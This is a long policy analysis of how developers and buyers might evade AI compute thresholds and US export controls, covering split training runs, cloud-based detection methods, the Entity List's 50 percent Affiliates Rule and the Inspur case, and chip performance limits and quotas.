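The two rules leave a gap. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but A's own model is below the systemic-risk threshold and B's contribution is less than a third of A's. If A had done all the work, it would have had to notify the Commission. The outcome therefore depends on whether A and B are really separate. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the model's weights (its trained parameters), and they describe the one-third test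 as indicative, which leaves room to treat an artificial division as a single project. But identifying an artificial division requires investigating the relationship between the companies, because a count of operations can't show whether they are separate.

Distillation is another gap because a developer doesn't have to count the computation that trained the teacher model. It must count the computation used to generate private training data with the teacher, including any answers it throws away. If a student model takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and generating its private data took 10^24, the total is 3 × 10^24, even if training the teacher took 5 × 10^25.

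Splitting is harder for a developer than for a depositor in one respect. Ten deposits of $1,000 add up to $10,000, but ten separate models trained with 10^24 FLOP each do not add up to one model trained with 10^25. A developer who wants the large model must either pass the partly trained weights from one job to the next or synchronize several jobs by exchanging updates. These transfers leave traces that others may be able to see.

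### Identifying cloud customers

For now, regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders to object that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including on compute use (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

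Cloud providers could supply an independent figure, because they already meter the computing power they rent out. In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that providers keep records of large AI workloads, help regulators verify developers' reports, and in some cases enforce the rules.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which also introduced what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes as the first real-world example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reporting duty but not for the duty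 to identify customers, which rested on a separate order from 2021.

The proposal needed both compute reports and identity checks. A report that a customer used 10^25 FLOP means little if the same customer has nine other accounts, and verifying the customer's identity does little unless someone adds up the compute used across all of them. The proposal also covered only foreign customers, so a foreign developer with a convincing US company would have fallen outside it.

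### Detecting a split training run

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) explains how cloud providers could find a training run that a developer has split to stay under a threshold. Seferis and Fist call this splitting "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up cash deposits. Their method depends on five assumptions.

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run training at the frontier, the level of the most advanced models.
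2. Providers can record the hardware, running time, network traffic and energy use of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central regulator.
5. Developers want a new model within about 18 months.

Given the last assumption, Seferis and Fist aim to slow secret training rather than make it impossible. They count the method as a success if it stretches a run to three years or more, because by then the resulting model will be out of date.

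Providers already collect most of the data in the second assumption to run their businesses. The other assumptions are less certain. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, where the cloud provider and the developer are the same company, so no outside provider can report the training. Cloud providers collect customers' names, billing addresses and card details, but verifying them is harder. Seferis and Fist consider the sharing of reports mainly a political problem, because countries would have to agree on a common system. To protect privacy, they suggest replacing customers' legal names with identifiers. Two providers could then add up a customer's jobs only if both arrived at the same identifier for that customer.

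The method first sorts jobs by how much they look like training. It compares each job's total number of operations, throughput (operations per second), and bandwidth between machines with a threshold for each. High bandwidth matters because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A job that exceeds all three thresholds, or that the customer declares as training, is classed as "training". A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training", and the rest are "non-training". If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest sorting from 10^24 upwards, so that the method doesn't discard the pieces of a larger run.

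The method then adds up each customer's consecutive jobs that could be training. Suppose a customer runs four jobs of 3 × 10^25 operations, each lasting 40 days. No single job reaches 10^26, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26, so the method lists the customer for inspection. It also adds up jobs that run side by side if they exchange more than a set amount of data. A final check combines consecutive and side-by-side jobs, in case a developer splits a run in both ways.

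If the accounts train in parallel, the split should be detectable mainly from the data they have to exchange. Under ordinary methods, machines that train copies of a model exchange updates about as large as the model after every step. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, occupies 200 gigabytes, so 500,000 steps would produce 100 million gigabytes of traffic. Researchers have cut such traffic by a factor of about 500 in experiments with small models, but the same reduction here would still leave 200,000 gigabytes. As Seferis and Fist point out, a training job normally has little reason to exchange data with the outside world, so even the reduced traffic should stand out.

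They acknowledge that the method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end. Small experiments have done this with "experts", sections of a model that each handle some of the input. If it worked at the frontier, ten modest training jobs could produce one large model, and the comparison with cash deposits would be much closer.

A developer might also disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can only add activity, such as extra calculations or meaningless traffic. The training operations still have to run, and the meter counts them, so a job above a threshold stays above it.

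This argument is strong for any given training method, but it weakens over time because better algorithms do reduce the computation needed. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. A developer whose permitted speed would stretch a training run to three years could instead wait a year, use the improved methods, and finish in one more year. Seferis and Fist propose reviewing the thresholds regularly, which helps only if the reviews keep pace with these improvements.

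### If the customer's identity is false

The search for combinations begins with a customer ID, so it is an aggregation rule like the one for bank deposits. A developer with four names could run each of the four 40-day jobs under a different name, and the total for each customer would be only 3 × 10^25.

A training run split this way would still exceed the throughput threshold. Seferis and Fist want this threshold low enough that training a frontier model at the permitted speed would take three to four years. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 10^18 per second, which is the peak speed of roughly 1,100 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Each of the 40-day jobs runs about eight times as fast as that, so each would lead to an inspection, whatever name it was under. If the developer slowed every job to the permitted speed and ran them one after another, the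 whole run would take three years, however many names it used.

False names do help when the jobs run at the same time. With twelve names, each running just under the permitted speed, the developer would finish in three months. Each job would still count as "potentially training" because it would involve about 8 × 10^24 operations. The method fails only at the next step, because it never compares jobs from different customers.

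A regulator could fix this by using data traffic to identify which large jobs exchange updates, regardless of who the customers are. The number of jobs should be manageable. At $2 per chip-hour, a job of 10^24 operations on H100s costs about $560,000 even at peak speed, so most cloud customers would never be included. Matching traffic between two providers would be harder than within one, and the search would also flag some honest customers, such as two laboratories working on a joint project. But registering under a new name would no longer give a customer a new compute allowance, at least as long as the jobs need to communicate.

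The throughput rule can cause false alarms. Read literally, it sends a customer to inspection for renting 1,100 H100s for a single hour, although that job could use at most about 4 × 10^21 operations, a 25,000th of the legal threshold of 10^26. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25, renting about 110 chips, or fourteen standard servers, would be enough to trigger inspection. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be involved. That seems reasonable for 10^26 but doubtful for 10^25. If regulators relied only on totals to spare honest customers, the developer with four names would again avoid inspection.

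Extra identities should be harder to obtain for renting chips than for using an AI service. A customer that rents 1,100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each pays about $19 million. A cloud provider can afford to spend $10,000 checking such a customer, which would make no sense for someone with a $20 subscription. It could ask who owns the company, where its money comes from and who will use the result. Shell companies can still pass if the provider looks only at registration papers, and the provider has little commercial reason to question such a large customer closely.

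### Hardware outside the cloud

None of this helps if a developer buys its own chips instead of renting them from cloud providers. Regulators could then require owners to register large clusters. But Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a developer could spread hardware over sites that each fall below the registration threshold and still train a large model, at extra cost.

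Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases this on a simulator and extrapolates far beyond published distributed training runs. The extra cost of a frontier run is therefore quite uncertain, though Rahman considers the general finding robust. The finding doesn't directly contradict Seferis and Fist, because they assume that a cloud provider meters every large job, while Rahman's developer avoids being metered. Rahman does disagree with them about how easily network traffic reveals a split run. Seferis and Fist expect to recognise the traffic by its volume and regularity, whereas Rahman thinks monitoring the public internet would probably fail, because encryption hides the content and the volume needn't be unusual.

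Whether a developer would split training across accounts depends on what the law requires. Seferis and Fist put the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million when they wrote. If splitting raised that by only a fifth, the developer would pay $20 million to avoid publishing some reports in California, where the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. That doesn't seem worth the cost under present laws. A ban on training above a threshold would give developers a stronger reason to split, because one determined to have the model would have no legal way to get it. Rahman also considers the extra cost unattractive today and expects that to change if developers face tighter rules.

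Rahman's preferred remedies don't depend much on the names that developers use. A chip registry would record who holds each AI chip and when it changes hands or goes out of service. Dispersed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips than a single cluster would, and it is harder to assemble them unnoticed. Future chips could also be located roughly by how quickly they respond to signals from known locations, since no response can travel faster than light. But most chips now in use can't do this, and old chips can work alongside new ones, so location checks would remain incomplete for years.

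Rahman thinks cluster thresholds should also cover memory. Existing proposals define a cluster only by its processing speed, but a site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Scher and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training, would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman would also register every cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, and estimates that this would raise the cost of secretly training a model at 10^25 FLOP by roughly half and require about five times as many sites. Ordinary research workstations would stay below the limit. But 16 H100s fill only two standard servers, so a university department with three would have to register, and that burden seems heavier than Rahman acknowledges.

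More sites also mean more people who could report what is going on. Rahman recommends rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Whistleblowing may be the best remedy for false names in particular, because a technician who installs machines for five supposedly unrelated companies is well placed to notice that they have the same manager. It also needs no new hardware, but it works poorly against governments, because an insider abroad may have nobody safe to tell.

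Inspectors could follow up such reports at short notice, as US and Russian inspectors did at each other's nuclear sites. One site may hold evidence that leads to the others. Rahman advises visiting suspected sites at the same time, since a dispersed training run can survive the loss of a few. Investigators could also audit large hardware purchases, as they do for structured payments. Rahman rejects caps on internet speed because they would penalize everyone with a fast connection. Rahman rates all the recommended measures as less effective against states than against private developers, or at best equally effective.

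### Compute as a proxy for capability

Even a regulator that counted training compute perfectly could watch the wrong models, because what matters is what a model can do. Compute predicts the average error of a model's outputs fairly smoothly, but it predicts particular abilities much less well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. For many purposes this explanation makes little difference, because a nearly correct answer may be useless.

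Better algorithms also allow more capable models to fall below a fixed threshold. The same article cites research finding that algorithmic improvements have been equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP to train would need about 6 × 10^23 three years later. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra training compute by fine-tuning it, or let it use more computation on each answer. Neither law counts the computation used to answer users.

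California's legislators recognised part of this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. The European Commission also calls training compute an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable criterion at present.

The main reply is that a threshold only has to select models for closer examination. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, when there is no finished model to test, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. Because so much computation is expensive, the rule also excludes most universities and small companies without anyone having to examine them. Some errors are acceptable if there is a way to correct them. In the EU, a provider can contest the classification of a model above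 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below it. SB 53 gives no one the power to designate models below its threshold, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside the law until the legislature acts.

This reply is convincing for disclosure and testing, where a mistake means some extra work for a developer. It would be less convincing for a ban, which would prohibit harmless models above the threshold and leave dangerous ones below it legal. The reply also assumes that somebody keeps the threshold up to date, and Brussels has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can make the change itself.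 According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, it still hadn't committed to one in April 2026, although tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP.

Raising the compute threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, and it would let cloud providers look for split training runs without inspecting everyone who rents a hundred chips. But it would also exempt newer, more efficient models that reach the same abilities with less computation. California faces the same choice. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and each year after, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. But the legislature removed a provision from the bill that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covers.

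## The US Entity List and the 50 percent ownership rule

A developer that doesn't use the cloud has to buy its own chips, and whether a US supplier may ship to it depends partly on who the developer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, publishes an Entity List of foreign companies, research institutes and people. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed party goods that fall under US export rules, and BIS usually presumes it will refuse. Some entries cover all such goods, while others cover only the more sensitive ones. Separate rules restrict advanced chips by their performance, regardless of who buys them.

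Each Entity List entry applies to a legal person. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) explain that an entry covers a company's branches and divisions, because they are legally part of it, but not separately incorporated subsidiaries, sister companies or the parent. A listed company can therefore set up a subsidiary, and exporters may in principle sell to it until BIS lists it too.

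BIS can still act against an unlisted company that serves as a front for a listed one, but it must show what the arrangement was for, as with structured cash deposits. BIS can also list an address, in which case any buyer or recipient operating there needs a licence, whatever its name. This suits buildings where a corporate services firm houses many companies. Near matches count, so "123 Queens Road East" and "123 Queens Street East" in Hong Kong are treated as the same address. But another office is cheap to rent, and honest tenants at the old address need licences too.

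A new identity is worth far more under the Entity List than on an AI service, because a second account adds only a second quota, while the List doesn't limit how much an unlisted company can buy. Suppose a trading company with a real office and a plausible history costs $100,000 to set up and lasts two years before BIS lists it. If it buys $50 million worth of servers a year, the new identity adds 0.1 percent to their price.

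### Inspur and its subsidiaries

BIS added Inspur Group, China's largest server maker, to the list on 2 March 2023 but did not add six Inspur subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan, until late March 2025. According to BIS (2025), the six had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods.

For the two years in between, suppliers had to work out for themselves whether the restrictions on Inspur also applied to its subsidiaries. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* recalls that chip companies were trying to assess this in 2023. Reuters could not immediately determine whether Nvidia and AMD had continued to do business with the subsidiaries.

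One of the six, Inspur Electronic, wholly owns a US company called Aivres Systems. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Aivres sells AI systems with Nvidia's most advanced processors, which Nvidia couldn't sell to China at the time. According to OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, Inspur renamed its US subsidiary Aivres after the 2023 listing, and Aivres kept acquiring Nvidia chips and servers and exporting them through Southeast Asia. Chinese firms with military links were reportedly among those that gained access. These details deserve some caution because the entry is an AI-generated summary of a press article, and the federal investigations it mentions are not findings of guilt. The ownership structure and the dates of the listings are better established.

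### Adding up the owners' shares

The US Treasury had faced the same problem years earlier. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks the property of people and companies on its sanctions list, and Americans generally may not deal with them. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *New Sanctions Guidance Increases Due Diligence Burden on Companies* (2014), OFAC's 2008 guidance automatically blocked any company in which a blocked person owned 50 percent or more.

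That left blocked persons free to split the ownership of a company. If two of them owned 40 percent each, OFAC's informal advice was that the company wasn't automatically blocked, according to the law firm White & Case. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities* (August 2014) ended this by counting all blocked owners' shares together.

BIS adopted the same test in its Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025), which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule automatically covers any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own a combined 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. Shares held by companies on BIS's separate list of military end users and by certain parties under Treasury sanctions also count towards the total.

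Suppose listed companies A and B own 30 percent and 21 percent of a server distributor, X. Together they own 51 percent, so an exporter needs a licence to sell to X just as it would to sell to A or B. If A and B have different licence terms, X gets the stricter ones, even if they come from the smaller shareholder. If B owned only 19 percent, the total would be 49 percent and X would fall outside the automatic rule. BIS would still treat the two stakes as a red flag, a sign that the goods may be diverted and that the exporter should investigate.

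| Who owns X | Share that counts | Automatically covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A 30%, B 21% | 51% | yes |
| A 30%, B 19% | 49% | no |
| A 30%, B 30%, neither in control | 60% | yes |
| A 49%, with the right to run X | 49% | no |
| P 50%, and A owns 50% of P | 50% | yes |
| P 100%, and A owns 49% of P | 0% | no |

BIS doesn't multiply the shares along a chain of companies. If A, a listed company, owns half of P and P owns half of X, A's economic interest in X is only 25 percent. The rule still covers X, because it covers P and so counts P's whole 50 percent. If X owned half of Y, the rule would cover Y too, though A's economic interest in it would be only an eighth. But if A owns 49 percent of P and P owns all of X, the rule covers neither P nor X, even though A has nearly half the economic interest in X. OFAC counts indirect ownership only through companies at least half owned by blocked persons,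 and the law firm Davis Polk thinks BIS is likely to do much the same.

The ownership calculation is easy to get wrong. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents around 270 American companies that do business in China, asked BIS for a clear method and included an example. A listed company owns 30 percent of X, and a second company, half owned by a listed company, owns another 25 percent. The council counted half of the 25 percent, added the 30 and got 42.5 percent, which would leave X uncovered. Under the text of the rule, the second company's full 25 percent counts, so the total is 55 percent.

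### How Inspur would have fared

The main argument for an ownership rule is that BIS no longer has to name each new company on the list. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it had frequently published new rules to add affiliates of listed companies, and that those companies could always create more. Under the Affiliates Rule, a listed company's wholly owned subsidiary is covered from the day it is founded. An evader has to find outsiders who hold, or appear to hold, more than half of the shares. If they charge 2 percent of the purchases for lending their names, the trading company above pays an extra $2 million on $100 million worth of servers. It also risks having its nominal owners take the goods.

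The 50 percent rule would have missed important parts of the Inspur case, although it is the kind of case BIS had in mind. Inspur Group owned only a third of Inspur Electronic at the time of the 2025 listing, according to SiliconANGLE. If it held the same share in 2023 and no other listed party held a large stake, the rule would not have automatically covered Inspur Electronic, even though BIS describes the company as a subsidiary. Exporters would have had to resolve a red flag, but could have gone ahead once they had established that Inspur Group owned less than half of Inspur Electronic and that the goods weren't bound for Inspur Group.

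Aivres falls outside the rule for a different reason. Inspur Electronic, which has been on the list since March 2025, owns all of Aivres, but the rule applies only to foreign companies. A sale to Aivres within the United States isn't an export. Aivres does need a licence to export to a listed party, but a Southeast Asian distributor with no listed owner isn't a listed party. Because FinCEN no longer requires US businesses to disclose their true owners, a less well-known company than Aivres could be hard to connect with a Chinese parent.

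A test of control would suit Inspur Electronic better than a test of ownership, if Inspur Group runs it with a third of the shares. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) notes that BIS's guidance on the rule covers only ownership. The US-China Business Council considers this a mismatch, because two unrelated companies on the Entity List that own 30 percent each trigger the rule although neither is in charge, while one listed company with 49 percent and special rights to run the business doesn't. The Council suggests covering a company only if a single listed owner holds at least half of it or otherwise controls it.

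The first half of that proposal would reopen the gap that OFAC closed in 2014. Listed companies could split a venture among themselves, and it is hard to judge from outside whether they are really unrelated, especially if the same government backs them. Control is also harder to check than a percentage, because the agreement that gives a minority shareholder its powers may be private. Keeping the 50 percent total and adding control as a second trigger would probably be better. That would catch more evasion, though exporters would have even more to investigate. OFAC already blocks companies because of who controls them under some of its programmes, and its 2014 guidance gave Cuba and Sudan as examples.

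### When the exporter can't find the owner

An exporter that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out how large the owner's share is, whereas banks need only act on the links they know about. If the exporter can't find out, it must apply for a licence (unless one of the few exceptions applies) and explain how it tried. Hiding the size of a stake therefore doesn't help a listed company once the exporter knows the stake exists.

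An owner might still evade the rule by hiding its stake entirely, so BIS added that exporters are strictly liable. An exporter that sells to a covered company breaks the rule even if it did not know who the owner was, though its lack of knowledge can affect the penalty. The US-China Business Council argues that the regulations do not support strict liability, because the prohibition it considers relevant applies to people who "knowingly" export to a restricted user. It asked BIS to write the knowledge standard into the rule.

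Strict liability gives exporters a reason to investigate, but refusing the customer is often cheaper. Suppose an exporter would make $10,000 on a sale and expects a $1 million penalty if the buyer turns out to be covered. It should refuse if the chance of that is above 1 percent, so it may turn away ninety-nine honest customers for every one the rule is meant to stop.

The US-China Business Council gives the example of Chinese civilian hospitals that carry military designations. Outsiders cannot easily find out who owns many of them, so suppliers withhold everything from MRI machines to basic reagents until they have a licence. The council said in November 2025 that critical medical supplies were already being delayed. Its members want to sell to China, so it has an interest in such examples, but its explanation is plausible because many Entity List entries cover low-technology goods as well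 as chips.

The council would let an exporter go ahead with non-sensitive goods if it had obtained official company records, a report from a reputable ownership database and a signed statement from the customer, and had found nothing to contradict them. The exporter could then rely on the result for a year. This would save honest companies a good deal of trouble, but evaders would also know exactly which documents to prepare, and a shell company with stand-ins as its registered shareholders could supply all three. That risk is easier to accept because the arrangement covers only non-sensitive goods, which presumably exclude AI chips.

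### Who pays for the search

BIS expected the rule to produce 245 extra licence applications a year. At its estimate of 29.4 minutes per form, that is about 120 hours of paperwork a year worldwide. The US-China Business Council estimates that the rule directly covers more than 20,000 Chinese companies, and says that data providers were charging individual firms six-figure sums for ownership screening.

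These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Filling in the form is the last step, and most of the work is finding out which customers need one. Before the rule, an exporter could check names against a government database, but BIS acknowledged that under the rule the database no longer included every company that needed a licence. The 245 applications for more than 20,000 companies amount to about one for every eighty. Many of those companies may never buy American goods, but the low number also fits the council's claim that exporters simply stop selling.

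BIS answered that exporters should already be doing this research for OFAC. That is partly fair, since a company that screens for blocked owners can use the same software and staff to look for listed ones. The council objects that OFAC has a single list backed by government intelligence on ownership, while the Affiliates Rule combines several lists and leaves the tracing to companies. The council wants BIS to publish a list of known affiliates, and BIS has said it may give guidance on particular companies, as OFAC does. Even an incomplete list would save thousands of exporters from researching the same customers separately.

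The council would rather have BIS name problematic affiliates one at a time, and says BIS can act swiftly when a listed company spins off a subsidiary to avoid the controls. But BIS listed Inspur Group's subsidiaries two years after the group itself, which suggests that it doesn't always act swiftly.

Companies that the rule covers by mistake, or that pose no risk, can ask for an exclusion. But the committee that runs the list must vote unanimously to modify an entry, although it can add one by majority vote. The council says removal requests are rare and seldom succeed, so an innocent affiliate may find it easier to change its shareholders than to persuade the committee.

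### The suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. China retaliated with restrictions on US companies, and the two governments then reached a trade truce. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 and scheduled it to return automatically a year later. The order doesn't mention the truce, but the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2025) reported that the suspension followed trade talks with China.

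The Affiliates Rule did not return on schedule. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) again linked the decision to the truce. China extended its own suspensions on the same schedule. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that controls dating from April 2025 were paused for another two months from 10 November. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) adds that China also extended pauses on tariffs, port fees and measures against another 11 companies. As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, so an unlisted subsidiary is again outside the Entity List unless it acts for its parent.

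In September 2025, BIS called that older standard insufficient to protect national security. Restoring it may have been a reasonable trade, depending on what the United States got in return, but it shows a weakness of broad rules. Suspending the Affiliates Rule released thousands of companies at once, while a government that lists companies individually can remove just one in a negotiation. A published end date also gives listed owners time to reduce their stakes to 49 percent before the rule returns. The rule may return in a different form, since BIS says it will consider the public comments in future rulemaking.

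Diplomacy also affects the list itself. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. An ownership rule has no effect in such a case, because it covers subsidiaries only when their parent is already on the list.

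Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also had a rule on advanced chips that doesn't depend on whether a company is listed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. This applies to a new subsidiary of such a parent from the start. The supplier still has to find out who the ultimate parent is, and even a 49 percent stake may not settle that.

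## Chip performance limits and purchase quotas

BIS requires a licence to export advanced chips to China if they reach certain performance figures, whether the buyer is a listed company, its new subsidiary or an unknown firm. A buyer in China therefore can't avoid the requirement by using a new company name. But a chip's designer can change the chip to stay below the limits, as Nvidia did within weeks of the first ones.

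### The 2022 thresholds

BIS published those limits on 7 October 2022. They covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, for instance while they train a model together, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second.

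Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, scored 4,992 on speed and exactly 600 on interconnect. Lowering either figure was enough to avoid the rule. By early November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both chips calculated as fast as the originals for AI work.

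This was legal, and the slower connection was a modest handicap. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model describes training on 2,048 H800s. The company's engineers worked hard to get around the slower connection, but they produced a model close to the frontier.

### Total processing performance and density

BIS rewrote the definition in October 2023. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it removed interconnect bandwidth and added a measure called performance density, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. It also put the speed threshold in terms of total processing performance (TPP):

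TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains a model. The formula has a 2 because this counts as two operations. An H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

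Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of this silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4.

The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, a second group below that covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS's reason was that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

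| Nvidia chip | Interconnect (GB/s) | TPP | Density | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | covered | covered |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | not covered | covered |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | covered | covered |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | not covered | covered |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | not covered | not covered |

Suppose Nvidia split the H100's design into four separate chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, so a threshold of 4,800 alone would let a buyer order four of them instead of one H100. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's chip area, so its performance density would still be 19.4, which would keep all four under control.

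The protection doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. If an H100's performance were split equally among ten chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall outside both groups, however dense it was. BIS presumably needed a floor like this to keep ordinary consumer electronics out of the rule. Replacing 10,000 H100s in a cluster would then take 100,000 of these small chips, with far more wiring between them and more power lost in moving data.

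A designer can also spread the performance over more silicon. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 escapes the limits if its density is below 3.2. Matching one H100 with such chips takes at least 4,900 square millimetres of silicon, about six times as much as the H100 uses. The density limit therefore makes the same amount of computing power more expensive but doesn't cap how much anyone can buy.

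Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, gave up arithmetic performance to comply. Its TPP is just over 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is safely below 3.2. It takes almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. But the definition doesn't count memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the original H100, which helps a great deal when a finished model answers users. The US government halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

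A manufacturer can thus get around a performance limit by redesigning its chip, roughly as a buyer can get around the Entity List by using a new company name. Redesigning a chip is much harder than registering a company, though, because only a handful of firms can design a competitive AI chip. Those firms also publish their chips' specifications, so BIS doesn't have to discover the change. It still took BIS a year to deal with the A800 and H800, and the new definition didn't affect the chips that Chinese companies had already bought.

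### Quotas for recipients and for countries

None of these thresholds limits how many chips a country can buy. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to set such limits for most of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule left eighteen close allies and partners largely free to buy chips, continued to bar sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and gave all other countries quotas measured in TPP.

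An exception for small orders let each recipient get chips without a licence, up to a quota of 26.9 million combined TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year. These chips did not count towards any national total.

The other quota applied to a whole country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that BIS would approve licences by default until a country had received chips totalling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, and deny them by default after that. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota to 1.58 billion TPP by reaching an arrangement with the US government.

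Suppose every recipient in a country used its full exception in all three years.

| Recipients | Total under the exception, 2025–2027 | In H100s | Country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7 million TPP | about 5,100 | 790 million TPP |
| 10 | 807 million TPP | about 51,000 | 790 million TPP |
| 100 | 8.07 billion TPP | about 510,000 | 790 million TPP |

Ten recipients could together import more chips under the exception than the country's entire cap allowed, and those chips did not count toward the cap. Each further recipient added another 80.7 million TPP to the total allowed under the exception, whereas recipients under the cap had to share a fixed amount.

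The exception was meant for universities, hospitals and small firms, but it would also have been valuable to smugglers. A year's allowance of 1,700 H100s costs $51 million at $30,000 per chip. If setting up a plausible trading company costs $100,000, as in the earlier Entity List example, using a new company to obtain another allowance adds only about 0.2 percent to the price of the chips. A rule that counted related companies' purchases together would help only to the extent that exporters could find out who owned the companies.

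Countries are among the hardest identities to duplicate. But a cloud company that had used up its share in one country could build its next data centre in another, so the cap didn't limit how many chips one company could acquire worldwide. The cap was also crude, giving India, with more than 1.4 billion people, the same basic allowance as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000. The best argument for the small-order exception is that a university would have had to rely on it if a few large data centres had exhausted its country's cap.

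The quotas were never tested in practice. In May 2025, shortly before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed most of it only on 19 November 2026.

### Licensed sales to China

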